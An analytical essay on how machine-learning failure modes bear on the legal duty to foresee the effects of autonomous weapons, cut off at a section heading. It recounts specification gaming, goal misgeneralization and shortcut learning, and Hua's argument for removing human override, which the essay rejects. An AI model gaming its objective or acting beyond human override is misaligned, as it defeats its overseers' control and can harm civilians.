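# Machine-learning robustness and the legal demand for predictable weapons

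## What weapons law asks people to foresee and how machine learning fails

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Such weapons are older than modern artificial intelligence and include naval mines and ships' guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. In a 2017 study, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found 49 such systems among 154 weapons with some autonomy in targeting. Autonomous weapons generally ran on simple hand-written rules, according to *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and works to protect people in armed conflict.

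Machine learning changes how engineers program such a weapon. They supply examples of tanks and lorries, say, and a training procedure adjusts the program until it sorts the examples correctly, so engineers no longer write out the rule that separates the two. Researchers have found several ways in which such programs can do well in tests and badly afterwards. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs the conduct of war, obliges the people who approve and use a weapon to judge its effects before anyone fires it. Whether they can do that for a learned system depends on what the law requires, which is less obvious than it sounds, and on how the system can fail.

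Governments have defined autonomous weapons differently. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the definition above the "standard view" and attribute it to the US Department of Defense and the ICRC, among others. A United Nations expert group has agreed on similar wording for lethal systems, limited to those that can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence still reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could therefore state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The standard view covers landmines as well as drones with neural networks, so a weapon can be autonomous without machine learning.

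### The treaty rules

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, contains the most detailed treaty rules on how armed forces may attack. Three of its articles are the most relevant here.

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds the state. Lawyers call this check a legal review. The article does not prescribe a procedure or testing standard for the review, or require states to disclose the results.

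Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one (the textbook example is the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War) or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires (such as a contagious disease). Article 51(5) adds bombardment that treats several clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target, and disproportionate attacks, which "may be expected to cause" civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both sides of that comparison are forecasts, so an attack's proportionality depends on what people had reason to expect beforehand, even if the attack kills far more civilians than that or none at all.

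Under the precautions in Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if they expect that harm to be excessive. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty poses a problem for autonomous weapons because it has practical effect only while somebody can still see what is happening and stop the attack.

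### Predictability as an inference

The word "predictable" does not appear in the Protocol. Lawyers infer the demand for predictability from the duties just described. To direct a weapon at a military objective, an attacker needs good grounds for thinking that it will hit that objective and not the bus beside it. To limit a weapon's effects, someone has to know roughly what those effects will be and what governs their spread. Weighing expected civilian harm against expected advantage requires some forecast of the harm.

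The requirement inferred here is looser than the word "predictable" suggests. The proportionality rule depends on what an attacker expects, and an expectation can be probabilistic. A gunner cannot say where a particular shell will land, but firing tables give the spread of shells at a given range, and a commander can use that to plan a lawful attack. Random error does not by itself make a weapon unlawful. But the gunner has good reason to think that the spread measured on the test range will hold on the battlefield, and the user of a learned system may lack such a reason.

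The best account of how far states accept this inference is *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), which draws on government proposals and a closed workshop with 27 legal experts in Stockholm. States and experts seemed to agree that users of an autonomous weapon need some knowledge of how it works and how it will interact with its surroundings. Bruun and colleagues interpret this to mean that the humans responsible must be able to reasonably foresee and limit the system's behaviour and effects. States and experts did not agree on how much knowledge users need, to what standard, or how long before the strike. States also disagreed on whether unpredictability is a ground for banning a design, and several objected that unpredictability depends on the context of use.

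A further dispute in the same report concerns the phrase "specific military objective". Autonomous weapons work from target profiles, which are stored descriptions of what a target looks like to a sensor. Some lawyers hold that a class of objects, such as all launchers of a certain type, can count as a specific objective. Others hold that for autonomous weapons it must be one particular target. If a class is enough, the user has to predict that the weapon will strike only members of the class, and a very accurate machine-learning recogniser might satisfy the rule. If the objective must be a single target, a weapon that chooses among several launchers would struggle to satisfy the rule, however accurate it is.

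### The reviewer's question and the commander's

Two people have to make these forecasts, at different times and with different information. The reviewer assesses the weapon as a type, before it enters service. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, bases the test for a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature on "the normal or expected circumstances" of use, and requires that the weapon be capable of lawful use in all of them. Reviewers do not have to foresee every misuse, as the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol accepts, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

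A commander has to judge one particular attack, and a weapon that passed its review can still be wrong for it. Take a loitering munition, a small drone that circles until its sensor picks up a radar signal and then dives on the source. A reviewer would want to know whether it can tell military radars from civilian ones in the kinds of places where the armed forces plan to use it. A commander about to launch one near a port needs to know which radars are switched on there that night, whether one of them belongs to the harbour authority, and who lives nearby.

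How the work is divided between the reviewer and the commander depends on how strictly one reads the reviewer's test. Under the ICRC's wording, a weapon fails the test if it fails in even one normal setting. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* applies the label "inherently indiscriminate" only to weapons incapable of lawful use, so a weapon can pass if it works properly in a single setting, and the commander must then keep it there. This is hard with a learned system because the commander cannot rerun the tests and must rely on the operating conditions derived from them, meaning the stated range of places, weather, targets and other circumstances for which the system is approved.

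What counts as one attack is also somewhat unclear when a weapon stays active for hours and may strike several times. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which does not settle the question. The ICRC counts each strike as an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon, so the user must assess every possible strike at that moment.

The Protocol's terms "may be expected" and "feasible" do not specify how good a forecast has to be. The usual reference is the December 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo. The judges of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The standard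 is objective, so a commander's sincere optimism is no defence to the charge that the attack was disproportionate. But the reasonable person has only the commander's position and information, without the benefit of later laboratory analysis. For a criminal conviction, the judges also required that the accused launched the attack wilfully, knowing of circumstances that gave rise to the expectation of excessive casualties.

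Galić's case was about snipers, mortars and artillery, so extending it to weapons that use machine learning is an argument by analogy, though it seems a sound one. The information available to a commander would include the test report, the stated operating conditions and any warnings from the developer. A commander who has read that a recogniser was never trained on snow scenes, and who uses it in snow, could hardly call a failure there unexpected. The harder cases are those in which the engineers knew of a weakness but the commander did not, or specialists knew of a kind of failure in general but nobody had checked this system for it. The inquiries into the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 dealt with failures of roughly this sort.

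### States outside the Protocol

Several military powers never joined Additional Protocol I. The United States, Pakistan and Iran signed it in 1977 but have not ratified it. India, Israel and Turkey did not sign. Russia, China, Britain and France are parties.

States outside the treaty are still bound by customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise when states generally follow a practice and regard it as a legal obligation. Bruun and colleagues list customary rules that correspond to each duty of foresight, covering indiscriminate attacks, proportionality and precautions. The United States accepts the core of all three as binding, though it disputes some of the ICRC's formulations. Lawyers disagree on whether the legal review required by Article 36 has also become custom. The United States has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, before the Protocol existed.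 The ICRC derives a duty to check weapons from the general obligation to respect IHL, which binds everyone. This argument has some force, because a state that never examines a weapon can hardly know whether its soldiers can use it lawfully. The duty to foresee harm therefore applies to practically every army, but for some of them the formal review that should supply the evidence is a matter of policy.

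### Reliability, predictability and understandability

People who discuss autonomous weapons often conflate three properties. One is reliability, which is how often a system performs its function without failure under stated conditions. If 97 of every 100 fuzes in a batch detonate on impact within the stated temperature range, the batch is 97% reliable.

Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do or cause in given circumstances. A naval mine that detonates whenever a large steel hull passes over it is very reliable, but the sailor who lays it cannot say which ship will set it off, or when.

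Understandability is how well people can work out why a system produced a given output. An engineer can print out all ten million numbers in an image-recognition network and still not know why it labelled a bus a missile launcher.

The ICRC distinguishes predictability in the narrow sense, which is knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, from predictability in the broad sense, which is knowing the outcome. A mine is predictable only in the narrow sense. All autonomous weapons share some of this problem because their surroundings trigger them, and machine learning adds uncertainty about the process. The usual remedy is to restrict the weapon's task, area and period of operation. This also helps with learned systems, but only if someone knows which features of the surroundings affect the network's output.

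The duties in the Protocol concern outcomes, so the broad sense is the most directly relevant to them. Understanding the process gives people a reason to believe that a forecast will hold in places where nobody has tested it. Without that understanding, the forecast has to rest on test scores, which are averages. If a recogniser correctly identifies 97% of the vehicles in a test, and 3% of the vehicles are ambulances, it could have misidentified every ambulance. A reviewer who saw only the score could not tell whether the recogniser had made the error that matters most under IHL.

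### How engineers train and test a learned system

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To train an image recogniser, engineers collect pictures and label each one correctly. The model produces an answer for a picture, a formula called the loss function calculates how far that answer is from the label, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce this number, the loss. Training repeats these steps, often millions of times. The procedure doesn't specify which features of the picture the model should use, so the model can come to rely on any feature that reduces the loss.

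For testing, engineers keep some of the labelled pictures out of training. If the finished model gets 950 of 1,000 such pictures right, its measured accuracy p is 95%, and the standard formula for the margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) with n = 1,000, gives about 1.4 percentage points either way. This estimate is as good as the gunner's table only if the pictures that reach the system in use come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the test pictures. The margin accounts for chance in the choice of test pictures, but not for a change of source. Testing on a million more pictures from the old source would shrink the margin but would not show how accurate the model is on pictures from a new one.

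Reinforcement learning works by trial and error and suits tasks that consist of a series of actions, such as flying. The program, which researchers call an agent, acts in an environment, usually a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each step. Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. The engineers choose the reward but not the behaviour, and agents regularly learn manoeuvres that nobody had in mind. These manoeuvres account for much of the method's appeal and a good part of its difficulty.

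If engineers freeze the weights when training ends, the soldier uses the same system that the reviewer examined. Some designs would keep learning in the field. Lundgren and Wood judge that such systems "almost certainly" cannot undergo the testing and verification that a weapon needs before fielding, and it is hard to see how a review of last month's weights could cover today's. Freezing the weights removes that problem, but all four failures described next can still occur in a frozen model.

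### Four ways to pass a test and fail in use

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a system and the data it processes in use. For example, a recogniser trained on summer footage may be used in snow, or on vehicles with new camouflage netting. Its accuracy may collapse or hardly change, and nobody can tell which from the old test score.

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a clue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. John Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays could also identify which hospital system an image came from. The share of X-rays showing pneumonia differed widely between hospitals, so the hospital was a good predictor of the diagnosis. The networks usually did worse on images from hospitals outside the training data.

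Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not intend. In 2017 Ivaylo Popov and colleagues at DeepMind wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and part of the reward depended on the height of the red block's underside. The arm raised the underside by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system trained on a correct objective competently pursues a wrong goal in new conditions. Suppose engineers reward a drone for staying with a supply truck, and the truck happens to lead the convoy in every training run. A drone that follows whichever vehicle is in front earns full reward. If the truck later drops back to third place, that drone skilfully follows the wrong vehicle.

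These categories overlap, and a single accident may involve several of them, but they differ in how they can be detected. Anybody who watched the arm in the simulator, rather than just reading the score, could see the flipped block. The drone's mistake can't be seen during training, because "follow the truck" and "follow the leader" produce identical flights as long as the truck leads. The same is true of a recogniser that relies on a shortcut. Only a test in which the two rules produce different results can expose the wrong one, and somebody must think of the wrong rule before designing that test. Under the standard from the Galić judgment, the question would be whether a reasonably well-informed person could have thought of that rule.

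### The treaty talks

States may yet write rules specifically for autonomous weapons, but they have not agreed to negotiate a treaty. They have discussed the subject for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. As the legal news service JURIST reported, the parties gave an expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing IHL covers the technology. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia also refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating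 one, and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. For now, reviewers and commanders have to work with the general rules of 1977 and their customary counterparts.

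## The Red Cross position paper of 2025: predicting each strike or limiting the effects

The treaty rules require a forecast but do not specify what the user must predict. It might be the weapon's route, the object it will hit, the minute of the strike, or only how much civilian harm to expect. The ICRC's position paper, reissued in December 2025 with an executive summary, sets a strict standard that requires users to judge every strike the weapon could make. It also recommends limits on where and when such weapons may operate and what they may target. If these limits are tight enough, a user can meet the standard while knowing very little about what the weapon will do next. This is harder with learned systems because the limit on target type depends on the learned component itself.

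### Judging every possible strike

The ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it. The weapon strikes when a sensor reading matches a stored target profile, so that person does not choose the object, place or time of the strike. International humanitarian law requires a human to judge whether an attack is lawful. No human decision remains after activation, so the judgement must be made by then. The ICRC finds a precedent in the 1996 treaty rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine.

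Because the user does not know which strike will happen, the user must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. This includes allowing for relevant changes between activation and strike that are reasonably foreseeable. The arrival of refugees on the only road out of a besieged town would surely be foreseeable, but a wedding party taking a wrong turn probably would not be.

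This demand is closer to checking a list of what could trigger the weapon than to foreseeing each strike. Someone can be certain of not drawing a spade from a pack of cards by removing the spades beforehand, without predicting which card they will draw. Similarly, if everything in the area that could trigger the weapon is a lawful target and stands where the blast will not hurt civilians, every possible strike is lawful, and the user does not need to predict which one will occur. The ICRC accepts that users can make such an assessment only under strict constraints that reduce the number of possible outcomes.

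Most of the limits the position paper recommends are meant to restrict the effects of autonomous weapons. It would allow these weapons to strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the sonar profile of an enemy submarine, but a weapon set to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A requisitioned truck is also a lawful target only while soldiers are using it. The ICRC would also limit the area, duration and number of strikes, and keep the weapons away from civilians. Where feasible, users would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Otherwise, it would need a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

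Two of the paper's examples show what happens without such limits. In one, a commander activates a weapon against enemy troop carriers although civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. In the other, the commander doesn't know what else could trigger it. The ICRC regards both as indiscriminate attacks. The second is more important for machine learning, because the commander's ignorance is enough to make the attack indiscriminate, even if no civilian vehicle ever appears. The ICRC compares this to "blind firing". To avoid it, users must understand the sensors, the target profile, the likely errors, and the effects of weather, jamming and deception, just as the user of a laser-guided bomb must know that smoke can block the laser. An engineer can read the conditions for a strike from a hand-written profile, but nobody can do this with a trained network.

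### The claim about emergent behaviour

The paper's strongest statement on machine learning comes in a short passage on emergent behaviour in swarms, meaning group patterns that arise from the members' interactions and that no member's program describes. For example, drones that each keep their distance from their neighbours and head for the nearest unclaimed target might bunch together over a village, although nobody programmed them to. The ICRC reasons that people can know the performance of such systems only through "probability distributions tied to anticipated environmental inputs". It finds it hard to accept that a commander could then reasonably anticipate the effects, and concludes that such weapons "would likely be indiscriminate by nature". A weapon in that category is unlawful everywhere, whatever precautions its user takes.

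It is unclear how many weapons this conclusion covers. The passage begins with swarms and ends with "such machine learning-based" weapons, and just before it the ICRC discusses systems whose functioning can change during an attack. On a narrow reading, the conclusion applies only to swarms and to weapons that keep learning. But the paper's closing recommendations list weapons that "incorporate machine learning", without qualification, as likely to have unpredictable effects. That would include a recogniser whose weights the engineers froze before the legal review. The same recommendations contain a milder test, under which users must be able to predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". A probability distribution can provide that degree of certainty, so the ICRC needs a further reason to conclude that a weapon is unlawful because its effects are known only statistically.

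### Artillery and the unknown distribution

Gunners also work from a probability distribution. In a simple model, shells scatter around the aim point in a normal distribution, with the same standard deviation of σ metres along each axis. The share of shells that land more than d metres away is then exp(−d²/2σ²). With σ = 50 and a school 200 metres from the target, about one shell in 3,000 lands at least as far away as the school, and most of those land in other directions. Despite this risk, howitzers are not generally considered indiscriminate by nature.

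A weapon's use can be unlawful even if the distribution of its impacts is well known. In 1995 Croatian Serb forces fired M-87 Orkan rockets at Zagreb from near the limit of their range. The rocket's scatter was known, but it was far too wide for use against a city. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) recounts that the Yugoslav tribunal later treated the Orkan as an indiscriminate weapon because it could not be aimed at specific targets in Zagreb.

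A wrong distribution is a harder problem. Suppose an officer is 90% sure that σ is 50 metres, as listed in the firing table, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 100 metres in today's conditions. If it is 100 metres, about one shell in 7 lands more than 200 metres from the aim point. Averaged over both cases, the risk per shell is about 1 in 72. That is about forty times the figure in the firing table, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the table is wrong. Firing more shells doesn't average out this uncertainty, because if the table is wrong, it is wrong for every shell.

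Gunners can keep their uncertainty about how shells will scatter small. The physics is long established, and the scatter depends on a fairly short list of factors, such as range, charge, wind, air temperature and barrel wear. Crews can measure most of these, and an observer can watch the first rounds land and correct the aim. The list of factors that change a learned recogniser's error rate is open-ended. Engineers may suspect that snow or a new paint scheme matters, but they have no theory they can use to identify the other factors.

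Classification errors also differ from artillery errors in where the weapon lands. Shells that miss usually land near the target, and large misses are rarer than small ones, so civilians are safer the farther they are from the target. A munition that mistakes a school bus for a rocket launcher dives accurately onto the bus, which may be three kilometres from the nearest launcher.

Weapons that keep learning in the field are even harder to predict, because each one learns from its own distribution of data. Scherer (2016) points out in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* that a soldier trained on one M777 howitzer can operate any other, but would have to know what each learning weapon had learned in earlier battles. In his invented example, a weapon that has fought in the Caucasus is sent to Sana'a with orders to attack sniper nests. It fires a rocket at a house that resembles nests from the earlier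 war and kills ten civilians. The officers had given similar orders before without incident. Soldiers familiar with the street would have known that glare from a nearby glass building made the house a poor position for a sniper.

The ICRC's conclusion is sound for weapons whose distribution of outcomes nobody can establish for the conditions of use, or changes faster than anyone can measure. Statistical performance alone does not justify the same conclusion for a frozen recogniser. A stricter standard, which Kwik and Van Engers take from earlier legal writing, would outlaw a weapon if there is more than a remote possibility that it performs unforeseeably. Howitzers pass even under that standard, because the firing table accounts for shells that fall wide.

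### Predicting the win without the moves

The passage on swarms has another gap, between a weapon's behaviour and its effects. People can sometimes predict a result very well even when they cannot predict any of the steps that lead to it.

The idea goes back to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When he tried to write about a mind far more intelligent than a human one, his editor, John Campbell, told him that nobody could write that story. An author would have to be as clever as such a character to work out what it would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and others later developed the point using chess. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play at least as well by making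 that move. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves, but they could be surer that it would win as it became stronger.

A thought experiment in the LessWrong article *Vingean uncertainty* makes this more precise. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, a spectator assigns a probability to every legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The spectator has the same expectations about each program's next move, but should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. An odd move is probably a good one if Deep Blue chose it and a blunder if RandomBlue did.

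A weapon that behaves unpredictably does not always have unpredictable effects. A homing missile's path is unpredictable because the missile follows each swerve of the aircraft it is chasing, but following those swerves also makes its destination predictable. Designers may want some unpredictability. Kwik and Van Engers mention random elements that stop an enemy from gaming a system, and AI pilots trained by reinforcement learning have won simulated dogfights with tactics that human pilots would avoid.

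But the chess argument covers only the outcome the program is designed to achieve. The spectator expects Deep Blue to win because it selects its moves for winning, but has little basis for predicting the rest of the final position, such as whether White will still have both knights. A strong program gives up a knight whenever that helps it win. Much of IHL concerns what else an attack does besides destroying its target. A weapon that is extremely good at destroying launchers may destroy them beside a clinic, or by striking a power station, unless its objective or its physical limits prevent this, and its skill at destroying launchers is no evidence that they do.

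Chess also has an exact definition of checkmate, so programmers know that they have specified the right goal, and the game takes place on a closed board. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a top chess program might do on the board but can be confident that it will not reach out and upset the board. The novice can be confident of this without understanding the program's play, because the program has no means of doing it. The ICRC's limits on area, time and number of strikes are an attempt to confine a weapon in a similar way.

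Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, comes close to applying the chess argument to weapons. She suggests that engineers might one day program a learning weapon to minimise civilian harm, and that the best legal outcome might then require denying its supervisors the power to override it, because they would sometimes overrule a choice better than their own. This would be a serious argument if the weapon really had learned that objective. But a chess program can practise on millions of games whose results are beyond dispute, and nobody can score civilian harm in a simulated city with nearly as much confidence. Until somebody can, the override is one of the few protections against a weapon that has learned the wrong goal.

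### The case for judging expected effects

The opposing legal view is that the ICRC has applied the duty to the wrong thing. *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a US working paper for the UN expert group, stresses that the rules impose duties on people, not machines. The rules regulate "attacks", and switching on a weapon may be only part of an attack, or no attack at all.

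The paper distinguishes three uses of autonomy: a missile guides itself to a target the operator has already picked, a sensor helps the operator pick a target, or the weapon selects targets the operator did not know of at activation. The first two raise few new legal questions. Examples of the third are a system that shoots down incoming rockets and a field of anti-tank mines laid in a mountain pass. On the American view, the commander can respect the principle of distinction by intending to strike whatever military objectives appear and by using a weapon reliable enough to direct force at them. To respect proportionality, the commander must judge that the risk of civilian casualties from activating the weapon is not excessive. Warnings, monitoring and rounds that self-destruct in flight reduce that risk.

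In practice, the two sides differ in how they treat a small chance of a terrible mistake. If a weapon has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a bus, a literal reader of the ICRC's test will object that one of the possible strikes is unlawful. An American reviewer would weigh that chance with everything else. The ICRC's paper allows the second approach if it is read with its milder wording about reasonable certainty. Ruling that approach out would be strange, because every weapon has some chance of such a mistake.

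In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (*Texas National Security Review*), Wood (2026) extends the argument with a hypothetical case. An enemy command centre in a city usually has five to ten civilians inside and an office building next door. The target is important enough that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can use a precision-guided bomb, which will kill everyone in the building, or a small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to shoot three to five civilians. Wood argues that both weapons are directed at the command centre, and that the law requires the attacker to choose the drone because it will kill fewer civilians. In Wood's view, the drone executes a process that a human started, as an artillery shell does, and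 makes no decisions in the legal sense.

Much of the disagreement turns on what counts as one attack. If the attack is on the command centre, the cleaner with the mop is incidental harm, which the law tolerates within limits. If each selection of a target is an attack, as the ICRC holds, then the cleaner is the object of one. Wood's version has the advantage that it does not push commanders towards the deadlier weapon. (The ICRC would ban this drone in any case, because it is designed to target people.)

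But the example assumes the number that is hardest to get. To know that the drone will shoot three to five civilians, somebody must have discovered the mistake with the mops and telephones and measured how often it occurs in buildings like this one. On learned systems outside their tested conditions, the two camps are closer than their language suggests. Wood accepts that users must be able to make "reasonable and defensible assessments" of what will follow, and asks whether a weapon is "predictable enough for a particular mission". He also sets aside weapons that become unpredictable by learning, as a much narrower class than the one he is defending. The American paper concedes that a weapon which randomly engages civilian objects would appear to be inherently indiscriminate, and warns of unanticipated problems when soldiers use a weapon in ways that its developers and testers did not contemplate.

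The lawyer Alan Schuller proposes an intermediate test, which Hua describes and adopts as a starting point. It must be reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with IHL, but only behaviour that affects compliance has to be predictable. Whether a drone circles left or right, for example, usually does not matter. The UN expert group's *Rolling Text* (2025), the draft from which states have been negotiating, also focuses on effects. The December 2025 version called for an understanding of a weapon's "anticipated effects in different circumstances", which states would achieve through testing, realistic simulation and training. On balance, this focus on effects seems the better reading of the treaty rules, which refer to expected harm and not to flight paths, though it leaves open how a user can estimate that harm accurately.

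### A loitering munition in a box

A worked example shows how far limits can replace prediction. Take a loitering munition with a camera, a frozen learned recogniser and one warhead whose fragments are dangerous out to 60 metres. The commander sets a search box of 5 by 4 kilometres, a time limit of 30 minutes and a single target type, a certain tracked rocket launcher. Ordinary flight software, separate from the recogniser, keeps the munition inside the box and disables the warhead when time runs out. (The figures are invented.)

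Nobody can predict the munition's path, because it depends on what the camera picks up, but several of its effects have firm bounds. If the navigation can be wrong by 100 metres, all the harm from the explosion falls within the box and a strip 160 metres wide around it, about 23 square kilometres in total. There is at most one explosion, which happens within half an hour and endangers people within a circle of roughly one hectare. These bounds hold even if the recogniser is worthless. They do depend on the fuze, the clock and the navigation, and an enemy who feeds the munition false satellite signals could shift the whole box onto a town. But engineers have long experience of testing such components.

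These bounds settle the legal question only if the worst outcome they allow is acceptable. It may be acceptable in an evacuated valley, where a mistaken strike would hit a rock or an abandoned tractor. If the permitted area contains a market, the worst outcome is a massacre, and the commander needs to know how likely it is.

Even with a half-hour time limit, a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could enter the box from 30 kilometres away before the munition expires. A five-minute limit reduces that distance to five kilometres, which a patrol might be able to watch. Closing the roads would work better than either limit. Even with these measures, the attacker cannot know whether a launcher's crew will be trying to surrender when the munition arrives, or whether an ambulance will have stopped beside them. A live video link and a working abort command might deal with both problems, unless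 someone jams the link.

The user can partly assess indirect harm in advance, because power lines and fuel depots do not move. Military advantage is harder to predict, since destroying a launcher that has run out of rockets achieves less than destroying a loaded one. If the strikes belong to one concerted attack, such as several loitering weapons sent against the radars of an air-defence system, the ICRC allows the user to assess each strike's advantage in light of the whole attack. This allowance does not cover a munition sent out alone to look for whatever targets it can find.

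The commander may enter the target type on the same screen as the box and the time limit, but unlike those two limits, it depends on the recogniser's error rate. Suppose forty civilian vehicles are in the box, and the recogniser wrongly classifies 1% of such vehicles as launchers. If the munition inspects all forty before it finds a real launcher, and the errors are independent, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. At an error rate of 0.1% the chance is about 4%, and at 10% it is more than 98%. The commander can count the vehicles and close the roads, but must rely on an error rate that somebody else measured on other vehicles in another place.

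## The US Air Force missile recogniser that was right 25% of the time

An error rate measured under one set of conditions can be badly wrong under another. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles did well on the kind of data its developers had prepared it for. With a different sensor, it was right about 25% of the time, while its stated confidence was about 90%.

### What the general said

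The story comes from remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, which the news site Defense One reported in December 2021 under the headline *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. He was describing a test, not presenting a published test report, and his remarks leave out much of the detail.

The developers first gave the program data from a sensor that was looking for a single surface-to-surface missile from above and to one side. They then gave it data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program's confidence worried Simpson more than its drop in accuracy. It was "confidently wrong", he said, because "we fed it the wrong training data".

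The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from Simpson's account which change lowered the accuracy. The angle could have mattered because a missile on its launcher looks like a long cylinder above a row of wheels from the side, but like a narrow rectangle from overhead, much like a lorry carrying pipes. The developers could have separated the effect of the angle from that of the number by also testing single missiles from overhead and groups of missiles from the side.

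It is also unclear what the 25% measures. If the program only had to say whether a missile was present, and half the images contained one, random guessing would have scored 50%. It may instead have had to mark every missile in an image. In that case, a program designed to mark one missile per image would find a quarter of them if each new image contained four, even if the angle made no difference. The 90% could be the program's average confidence or the share of answers in which its confidence was high. Later retellings have made the case sound more certain than it is. In March 2026 Military Times described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", although Defense One had reported a test.

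Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, had already described "brittle" AI in a 2020 report as an algorithm that cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. She told Defense One that brittleness arises when too much of the training data comes from one vantage point. Makers of driverless cars can respond by filming more streets. But armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery and few pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from other angles, so developers increasingly generate artificial ones.

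### Project Maven's accuracy in 2024 and since

The best-known accuracy figures for a military recogniser in service, Project Maven, are also old. Maven is a Pentagon programme, begun in 2017, that uses machine learning to find objects in drone and satellite imagery. York (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported in the *Kyiv Independent* that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and only 30% in snow. Military Times attributes the figures to Pentagon data and puts Maven's rate below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility generally.

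Snow would certainly have been new to the earliest Maven models. Engineers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. Developers have presumably added other footage since, and the 2024 figures are weak evidence of how well Maven works now. No newer figures seem to be public, and Tech Brew was still quoting the 60% and 84% during the Iran war of 2026. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, describes the system's accuracy as "high" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

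More recent figures mostly concern speed. GZERO Media (2026), citing the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. The software company Shield AI told Aviation Week, in *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* (2026), that munitions using its software hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts. This is the company's own figure, and hits also depend on guidance and on who chose the target. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report by the American policy group SCSP, argues that computer vision is now technically mature and that the intelligence agencies have been slow to use it. The report may well be right about the technology, but a legal reviewer would need error rates for particular places and conditions.

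An attack can also go wrong when the recogniser has identified the object correctly. Shabibi describes the American night raid in October 2019 on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. The detection would count as a success in a test of object recognition, because there was a vehicle.

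### Camouflage in Ukraine

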